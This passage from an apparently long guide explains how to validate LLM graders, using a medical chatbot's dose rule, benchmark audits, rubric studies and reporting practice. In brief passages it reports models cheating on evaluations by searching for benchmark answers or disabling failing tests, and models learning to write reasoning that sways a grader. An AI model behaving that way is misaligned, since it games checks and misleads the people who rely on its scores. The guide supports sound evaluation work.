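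Even a correct reference can mislead a grader if a question has several good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving the grader a reference raised its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 0.645 to 0.919 on 500 pairs with a single acceptable answer. On 310 summaries, where many wordings are acceptable, the reference led the grader to mark more correct sentences as wrong, though this result was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

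*SoK* (2026), a review of grading for legal answers, describes a similar problem. A grader of German case solutions disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about conclusions reached by a different route from the reference. For the medical chatbot, "Ask a pharmacist before taking more" and "Keep to the packet dose" could both be correct, so storing one as the reference should not rule out the other.

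### Rubrics written by a model

A model-written rubric can be wrong in a less obvious way, because every criterion it includes may look sensible while the most important one is missing. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of responses. Two people wrote criteria for each request without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The researchers then changed only the source of the rubric.

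| Grader | Accuracy with no rubric | With its own rubric | With the human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven graders tested were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Writing more rubrics or revising them did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria taken at random from each human rubric, but 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

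The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary responses, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. This also explains how GPT-4o-mini could do worse than guessing.

One of their examples shows how a poor rubric can reverse a verdict. A user asked what savings 120,000 would produce over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the calculation, so the grader rejected a response that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%. A model-written medical rubric might reward a chatbot that gives a clear dose and penalise one that first asks how many tablets the user has already taken.

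*RubricRAG* (2026) gave a model human-written rubrics from similar requests before it wrote a new one. Of the methods tested, this produced scores closest to those from human rubrics, but the correlations across all methods were only 0.33 to 0.55. An evaluator can store a generated rubric as a draft, but should not call it the standard until experts have checked it for missing and faulty criteria.

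### When a machine-made label can count as ground truth

Sometimes the right answer is known before anyone grades a response. Dietz and colleagues describe how Canva, a design software company, tests its search engine. An LLM invents a document and then a query that a user might write to find it again, so that document is the correct result. This test checks whether the search engine finds the document, but only tests with real users can show whether the invented queries resemble real ones.

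An independent check can also establish that a label is correct, whoever or whatever proposed it. For example, a proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, and a failed proof doesn't show that the statement is false.

A software test is sound if it never passes a wrong program, and complete if it never rejects a right one. An evaluator can store a pass as ground truth if the test is sound, but needs a complete test before storing a failure. A program can only partly check the dose rule. It can confirm that eight tablets exceeds a limit of six, but can't reliably tell whether the chatbot recommended eight tablets or warned against them.

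Where no such check exists, people can label a random sample of the items themselves, without seeing the grader's labels, and compare the two. Raters should also not see anything else that could sway them. Morabito and colleagues, for example, hid the grader's scores, the model's identity and the advertising that participants had seen. If pharmacists find 6 errors in a random sample of 300 labels, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 4.3%. The evaluator should publish that interval with the labels.

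A single error rate, like raw agreement, can hide a serious weakness in one of the two labels. In the stratified sample of 600 answers described earlier, the pharmacists disagreed with 36% of the grader's "violation" labels but only 2.3% of its "no violation" labels. The answers labeled "no violation" might be good enough as a source of harmless examples, but those labeled "violation" still need to be checked.

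The acceptable error rate for labels also depends on how they are used. Labels with a 2% error rate can help identify a grader that is wrong 15% of the time, but they are a poor basis for choosing between graders that are wrong 2% and 3% of the time, especially if one grader makes the same errors that appear in the labels.

### Tests can be wrong too

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model's solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults that the reviewers missed.

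In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI found flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

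In one case, the tests tried to import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name appeared nowhere in the problem description. A correct solution that used a different name would fail.

OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems it found make up about 82 of the 500, so at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty. A model that solved all the rest would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%, so some of the remaining failures were probably caused by faults in the benchmark. The audit would also have missed most tests that pass wrong solutions, because those would mostly be on problems that o3 appeared to solve.

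OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

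The engineers in the second audit formed their own judgements before seeing the automated analysis and escalated disagreements for further review. This is a good model for correcting stored labels. However, they reviewed only tasks the filter had flagged. Also reviewing some of the other 445 would have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed.

### Correcting a stored label

Correcting a few human labels can change a result. Suppose the evaluator finds that the pharmacists used the wrong packet limit for one cold remedy, so 5 of the 200 responses were violations wrongly labelled harmless. The grader had flagged 4 of the 5. Its sensitivity stays at 80% (36 of 45), but its specificity rises from 89% to 91% (141 of 155). The corrected violation rate for the new chatbot rises from 9.8% to 12.6%, although the grader's verdicts have not changed.

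The evaluator should therefore give each set of labels a version number and report that number with every score. When she corrects a label, she should keep the old one and add a new entry with the correction's date, author and reason. She can then recalculate earlier scores so that comparisons between chatbots use the same labels.

A change in the rule needs different treatment. If the manufacturer lowers the packet limit in June, an answer from May may have been correct when the chatbot gave it. The evaluator should keep the answer's original label under the old rubric and add a second label under the new one, because replacing the original could record a correct answer as a mistake.

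### A record for one response

Dietz and colleagues recommend recording which model versions the grader and the system under test use. They also want anyone releasing training data to document how much of it came from LLMs. The table shows this advice applied to the borderline answer "Some people find that a second tablet helps."

| Field | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The full question and answer | User and chatbot, with the chatbot's version and the date |
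| Rubric | Dose rule, version 3 | Pharmacists, with the date they froze it |
| Raw grader output | The complete text, including the rationale | Grader, with a note of whether any reasoning is raw or summarised |
| Verdict | "Violation" | Parsing program, with its version |
| Grader version and prompt | Exact model name, settings and full prompt | Evaluation code |
| Blind human label | "No violation" | Pharmacist A, before seeing any grader output |
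| Label after reveal | "Violation" | Pharmacist A, after reading the verdict and rationale |
| Adjudicated label | "Violation" | Pharmacist B, after reading both arguments without knowing their source |
| Ground-truth status | Accepted in label set 2 | Evaluator, with the date, the reason and any earlier label |

The separate fields let the evaluator use the right label for each purpose. She uses the blind label to calculate the grader's agreement with people, so this response counts as a disagreement. She can use the adjudicated label as ground truth when she tests a different grader. If she later finds a fault in the parsing program, she can extract the verdict again from the raw output.

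If no pharmacist has seen a response, the three human fields should stay empty. Software that fills them with the grader's verdict would restart the circular process. The expert labels published with *No Free Labels* use a much simpler format, with fields for the question, conversation, turn, subject model, label, time and dataset. That may be enough for human labels alone, but a collection that includes machine-made labels also needs a field for each label's origin.

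The label after reveal can also help the evaluator detect careless approval. Dietz and colleagues suggest inserting some deliberately wrong labels to see whether reviewers object. The evaluator would have to mark the wrong labels clearly in the record and remove them before anyone used the data.

### The risks of keeping rationales

A grader's rationale can reveal a test's answer even if the evaluator keeps the reference file private. For example, "The response is wrong because the packet limit is six tablets" contains the reference answer. In OpenAI's first audit, the tested models from all three companies could reproduce an original solution or exact details of a problem from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommends protecting published benchmarks with passwords and adding canary strings, unique pieces of text that help developers find and remove test material from training data. The same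 precautions make sense for rationales.

Published rationales can also show developers what a grader rewards. Dietz and colleagues recommend hiding the grader's identity and prompt from developers during an evaluation, so they can't tailor their systems to the grader. An evaluator can still give a developer the rationale for a contested response while keeping rationales for future test questions private.

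Medical questions often contain personal data, and a grader's rationale may repeat it. If a user mentions that she is pregnant and the rationale cites this, deleting the conversation leaves the information in the grading log. The grader may also infer a condition that the user never mentioned. Each rationale therefore needs a link to its source conversation, so that the same access limits and deletion date apply to both. If operators need only the verdict, they can delete the rationale sooner.

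Reusing the outputs as training data is also risky. A chatbot trained on rationales that treat warnings as violations may learn to stop giving warnings, and a grader trained on them may learn to reward the change. Dietz and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of such training can amplify small biases, and suggest tracking performance on a fixed set of human-labelled examples. The record should state whether anyone may train on its contents. The calibration responses and their labels should stay out of training, or the evaluator will no longer be able to tell when a grader has got worse.

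## How should a grading pipeline be built and kept valid?

An evaluator can use labels that no grader has learned from to test each part of a grading pipeline before relying on it. She may also find that she doesn't need a grader. In the earlier comparison of correction methods, adding the grader's 2,000 verdicts to 200 fresh labels from pharmacists made the estimated violation rate only slightly more precise. A grader is more useful when she needs a verdict on every response or tests a new version of the chatbot every week.

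Automation can also change what an evaluation measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating can push evaluators towards properties that are easy for a machine to score rather than the ones they care about. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether the chatbot treats worried patients well might settle for counting excessive doses. The Network therefore recommends making the choice to automate an explicit step in the design.

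Part of the dose rule doesn't need a language model. A grader can extract the recommended dose, and code can compare it with the packet limit in a table. Code does this the same way every time, and if the manufacturer changes the limit, the engineer only has to update the table. But suppose the limit is six 500 mg tablets a day and the chatbot recommends 4 grams, which is eight tablets. Code that ignores the units will compare 4 with 6 and miss the violation. The evaluator should therefore test the combined result on labelled responses, not just the grader's extraction.

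### One rubric or several steps

An engineer can put the whole rubric in one prompt, ask about each criterion separately, or add steps that rewrite the rubric first. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study, compared five designs:

- **Single rubric:** one call to the grader with the whole rubric, which returns a score.
- **List of items:** a separate yes-or-no call for each item, with the results added up.
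- **Criteria decomposition:** another model turns the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and a program chooses their weights using 85 synthetic examples.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail before grading starts.
- **DSPy:** software searches for the prompt with the smallest error on synthetic examples.

The graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, each in a full-sized and a mini version), all now old. They scored school essays (PERSUADE), chatbots' responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), answers to specialised biology questions (BioTAQ) and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). Experts had already scored all of these. The researchers measured the average distance between the grader's score $\hat s_i$ and the experts' score $s_i$ as a share of the scale:

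$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|\hat s_i - s_i|}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 6, being one point out is an error of 20%.

The study's main result, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in this error, measures the benefit of a stronger grader model rather than a simpler prompt. The study attributes the reduction to the single rubric and reports that it was larger than for any other design, but the weaker graders used for comparison, Prometheus 13B on HarmBench and GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA, had also received that rubric. The designs can be compared fairly by averaging each one's error over the same five graders.

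| Dataset | Single rubric | Split criteria | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (235 essays) | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.5% | 25.8% |
| HarmBench (596 responses) | 11.9% | 25.7% | 45.4% | 20.5% |
| BioTAQ (48 answers) | 16.8% | 14.6% | 18.2% | 21.5% |
| TwistDNA (70 logs) | 5.8% | 9.2% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

"Split criteria" means criteria decomposition for the first two datasets and the list of items for the other two.

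The single rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four datasets. Its advantage over split criteria was largest on HarmBench, perhaps because complying with a harmful request is a single decision, and adding up many small criteria tends to produce a middling score. On BioTAQ, where a rubric could have 22 items, the itemized list helped the three smaller graders and slightly hurt the two larger ones. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance.

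Some of the worst results look more like software faults than poor judgement. Four of the five graders had the same error, 18.8%, with DSPy on TwistDNA, and four had errors of 43.6% or 43.7% with metaprompting on HarmBench. Different models rarely make identical errors, so these pipelines may have returned the same score for nearly every response. Dev and colleagues instead suggest that DSPy fitted the synthetic examples too closely and that metaprompting added noise. Reading a few raw outputs could show which explanation is right.

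The study supports starting with a single rubric and adding steps only if they reduce the grader's error against human labels. Separate marks also help an engineer find faults, so the study doesn't show that the medical grader should merge its two criteria. She can test the merged and separate versions on the same labelled responses.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1, using the single rubric, with non-experts. On the essays, its error was 3 points lower than that of three administrative assistants. On the biology answers, its error was 1.5 points lower than that of three research assistants, a difference that could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues calculated that the essay comparison was too small to detect a 3-point difference reliably.

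The difference in cost was much clearer. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in ten seconds for about 19 cents, while each assistant took five hours and cost $300. At the pay rate recommended by Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, a person would still cost about $80, roughly 400 times as much as GPT-4.1.

These figures leave out the cost of the expert labels needed to check whether the grader works. At 19 cents for 47 responses, grading 2,000 would cost about $8. If a pharmacist costs $60 an hour and takes a minute per response, labeling 200 responses would cost $200. Most of the budget would therefore go to validation, and a cheaper grader would save little.

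### Should the grader see the subject model's reasoning?

The medical grader needs the question, the response, the rubric and the packet limit, but not the chatbot's name, which can bias the verdict. A pairwise grader should get each pair in both orders.

Whether the grader should see the chatbot's reasoning depends on what the evaluation measures. The dose rule is about what the user reads. Suppose the chatbot reasons, "A double dose would exceed the limit, so I should say no," but then answers, "A double dose is fine." A grader that sees both might give the chatbot credit for knowing the limit, although the user received dangerous advice.

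For questions with a correct answer, seeing the reasoning may help a grader check the work, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose that showing the reasoning raises the share of right answers the grader accepts from 90% to 96%, and the share of wrong answers it accepts from 15% to 30%. If 90% of the answers are right, the grader's accuracy rises from 89.5% to 93.4%, even though it accepts twice as many wrong answers. If half are right, accuracy falls from 87.5% to 83%. The evaluator should therefore compare grading with and without the reasoning separately on right and wrong answers.

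To test a grader that looks for faults in reasoning, an evaluator can take correct solutions, change a number or remove a step in each, and count how often the grader detects the fault and locates it correctly. Running the grader on the unaltered solutions shows how often it reports a fault that isn't there.

Some evaluations depend on how the model reached its result. The Network notes that a model may score highly by searching for the benchmark's answers online or disabling a failing test. It suggests using LLMs to scan transcripts for such cheating and checking a sample of their findings against human labels. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes an LLM auditor that reads an agent's full transcript, checks it against fixed rules, quotes the evidence for each violation and rates its severity. On a customer-service benchmark,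 the most common violations it found were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores would not have revealed.

Auditing the reasoning in a separate grader call keeps it from influencing the verdict on the final answer. This matters more in training, where a model rewarded for good grades could learn to write reasoning that sways the grader. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it withholds chains of thought (a model's written reasoning) from automated graders during reinforcement learning.

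### Failed parses, aggregation and human review

The prompt should list the permitted verdicts, such as "violation", "no violation" and "cannot assess", and the code should reject anything else. Suppose the code instead counts responses without a valid verdict as harmless, and 60 of the 2,000 new responses fall into this group. The flag rate is then 18%, but it would be 21% if all 60 were violations. That 3-point gap is almost as wide as the sampling interval around the raw score.

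The code can retry each of these responses once, and a pharmacist can label any that fail again. The evaluator should count failures separately for each chatbot. If long answers often cause failures and the code counts those failures as harmless, a chatbot that writes longer answers will look safer.

How the code combines repeated runs also changes what the score means. The average over five runs estimates how often the chatbot breaks the rule, while the worst of the five shows whether it broke the rule in any of them. The Princeton researchers recommend running each task several times, because a model that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably.

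Grading errors can hide this difference. Suppose the chatbot answers a question safely in all five runs, and the grader has an independent 11.25% chance of wrongly flagging each answer. It will flag at least one of the five for 45% of such questions, so a consistent chatbot will look erratic. The Princeton researchers had a similar problem with a benchmark's answer key, because an agent that was confident and right looked overconfident when the key was wrong. When they used only tasks without known grading errors, almost every agent got better scores for predicting its own failures.

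The pipeline should also send some responses to human reviewers, including those below the confidence threshold and a random sample of the rest. Catching rarer errors requires a larger random sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that affects 2% of responses, reviewers would have to read about 150.

### How tuning on the validation labels inflates agreement

Suppose an engineer writes 20 versions of the grading prompt, tests them all on the same 200 labelled responses and keeps the one with the highest agreement. Even if all 20 are equally good, some will score higher on these responses by luck. If each prompt has a true agreement of $A$ and the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected agreement of the best of $k$ prompts on $n$ labelled responses is roughly

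$$A + c_k\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

Here $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table shows the result for a true agreement of 87% and a correlation of 0.5.

| Labelled responses | Best of 5 prompts | Best of 20 prompts | Best of 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.9% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
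| 200 | 89.0% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 88.4% | 88.9% |

With 200 labels and 20 prompts, the winning prompt appears to agree with the pharmacists on about 90% of responses. If chance agreement stayed the same, its kappa would be about 0.72 instead of 0.63. On new responses, its agreement would fall back to 87%.

Rewriting the prompt to fix particular mistakes can inflate agreement further. Suppose the grader wrongly flags "No. Twice the packet dose could damage your liver" and the engineer adds the instruction "Don't flag responses that mention liver damage." This corrects the verdict on that response, but the grader may now accept "Take two, it won't damage your liver."

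DSPy may have had a similar problem in the RAND study. GPT-4o's error on the essays was 11.9% with the single rubric but 33.3% with the prompt DSPy tuned. The researchers had one model write synthetic examples for a target score and another grade them, then kept only those whose grade matched the target. This filter probably removed difficult cases, so a prompt could do well on the remaining examples and badly on real essays.

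Inflated agreement also distorts the corrected violation rate. If tuning made the medical grader's specificity appear to be 92% when it was still 88.75%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate for the new chatbot would be 13.9% instead of 9.8%.

The remedy is to use separate data for tuning and for the final test. For experiments with the subject model's prompts, the Network recommends two to five items for initial exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. It also tells evaluators not to look at the final set while tuning. The same separation works for graders, but 20% to 30% of the items may contain too few violations to give a useful estimate of the grader's sensitivity. A fifth of the 200 medical responses is 40, which would contain only about eight violations. If the grader caught six of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 41% to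 93%. The Network notes that the number of items matters more than the percentage.

### Keeping the grader valid after a change

Evaluators should use a fixed version of the grader model where the provider offers one, because if they use a name that points to the latest version, the provider can change the grader without warning. The Network recommends version numbers for the evaluation too, with a major number for design changes and smaller ones for additions and bug fixes.

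Fixing the grader model's version doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. The Network explains that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness, because of how the provider batches requests. Different providers may also run the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. Before blaming an update for changed verdicts, the evaluator should run the old grader twice on the same responses to see how many verdicts change without an update.

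After every change, an evaluator should rerun the grader on a held-out set of labelled responses to catch faults. But if she keeps only the changes that improve the grader's score on that set, the set gradually becomes another tuning set. She therefore needs a second, sealed set for published figures. Once the sealed set has influenced a design choice, she needs to replace it with a newly labelled one.

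A few hundred labels can miss small changes in a grader's accuracy. To compare two versions of a grader on a yes-or-no question, pharmacists only need to label the responses on which the versions disagree, because exactly one version is right about each. Suppose an update changes 120 of the 2,000 verdicts. If the pharmacists agree with the new version on 70 and the old version on 50, the new one is right on 20 more responses, a gain of one percentage point. In the 200-response set, the same gain would be about two responses and easy to miss. The 120 labels can't provide new estimates of sensitivity and specificity by themselves, because they leave out the responses on which the versions agree.

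Some software tracks which validation applies to which grader. Drupal's *Trusting your judges* documents a grading tool that ties each validation to a particular version of the prompt. The tool also keeps labels for different qualities separate, so labels for accuracy don't count towards validating a grader that scores tone.

Different changes require different checks.

| Change | Check |
|---|---|
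| New parsing code | Parse the stored raw outputs again and compare the verdicts |
| New grader model or prompt | Rerun the labelled set and have people label a sample of the changed verdicts |
| Revised rubric | Have people relabel the calibration set under the new rubric |
| Retrained subject model | Label a fresh random sample of its responses |
| New task, such as doses for children | Run a new pilot, revise the rubric and label a fresh calibration set |

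A retrained subject model is the easiest of these changes to overlook because the grader itself hasn't changed. The grader may get the same result on the labelled set as last month even if the chatbot now writes kinds of answers the set doesn't contain. Users can cause the same problem by asking about a new medicine, so the evaluator should regularly label a small random sample of recent responses, even when no one has changed the system.

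### What official guidance asks for

The Network's guide, published in July 2026, recommends checking graders for bias and calibration as well as comparing them with human judgements. It suggests using several graders or rubrics, measuring agreement between them and applying methods such as prediction-powered inference. However, it sets no minimum number of human labels or level of agreement, so two evaluators could follow it and still validate their graders to very different standards.

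The guide recommends that evaluators record each change and its effect, note the settings they tried and rejected, and label each log as a debugging, development or final run. Without those labels, someone could later mistake a test of a half-finished prompt for an official result.

Evaluators reading transcripts should concentrate on failed runs and unusual outputs, and sort the faults into categories so they can track them across runs. Anyone checking a grader should also read some ordinary verdicts, because a confident false flag may not look unusual.

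The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which would include a test of the medical chatbot's dose rule. Its advice on validating graders still makes sense for such tests.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft of its voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March. According to the Princeton researchers' comment, the draft covers documenting settings, tracking results and debugging. It also advises evaluators to qualify their claims, suggests they consider reporting results for individual items as well as averages, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a requirement for meaningful safety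 evaluations of AI agents.

The Network's July guide still links to the initial public draft. A final version may have a different number, because a later NIST draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-801.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers need enough detail to judge both the grader and the subject model. The table shows what a report on the medical chatbot could include.

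| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | "Recommends more than the packet dose", rubric version 3 |
| Grader | Exact model version, provider, settings and full prompt |
| What the grader saw | The question, response and packet limit, but not the chatbot's name or reasoning |
| Reference labels | Blind labels from pharmacists for 200 random responses by the previous version of the chatbot |
| Grader's results on those labels | 32 correct flags, 18 false alarms, 8 misses and 142 harmless responses left unflagged |
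| Agreement among the pharmacists | Kappa between pairs of pharmacists who labelled the same responses |
| Tuning | 20 prompts tried, all on a separate set of responses |
| Missing verdicts | 60 of 2,000, counted as harmless; the flag rate would be 21% if all were violations |
| Result | 18% flagged; 9.8% after correction, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 16.9% |
| Changes since validation | The developers retrained the chatbot |
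| Possible conflicts | Whether the grader comes from the chatbot's model family or wrote any of its training data |
| Human review | The number of transcripts read, how the evaluator chose them and the faults found |

This table shows that the labels date from before the developers retrained the chatbot, a weakness that the corrected rate alone would not show. Next to the 9.8%, the evaluator should say whether anyone has checked the grader's error rates on the retrained chatbot.

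Evaluators sometimes have good reason to withhold part of this information. Dev and colleagues did not publish their rubrics for BioTAQ and TwistDNA, which contain sensitive biological content, but they published the errors for each grader and design. An evaluator who can't release a prompt can publish the grader's error counts and let an independent reviewer inspect the prompt in private.
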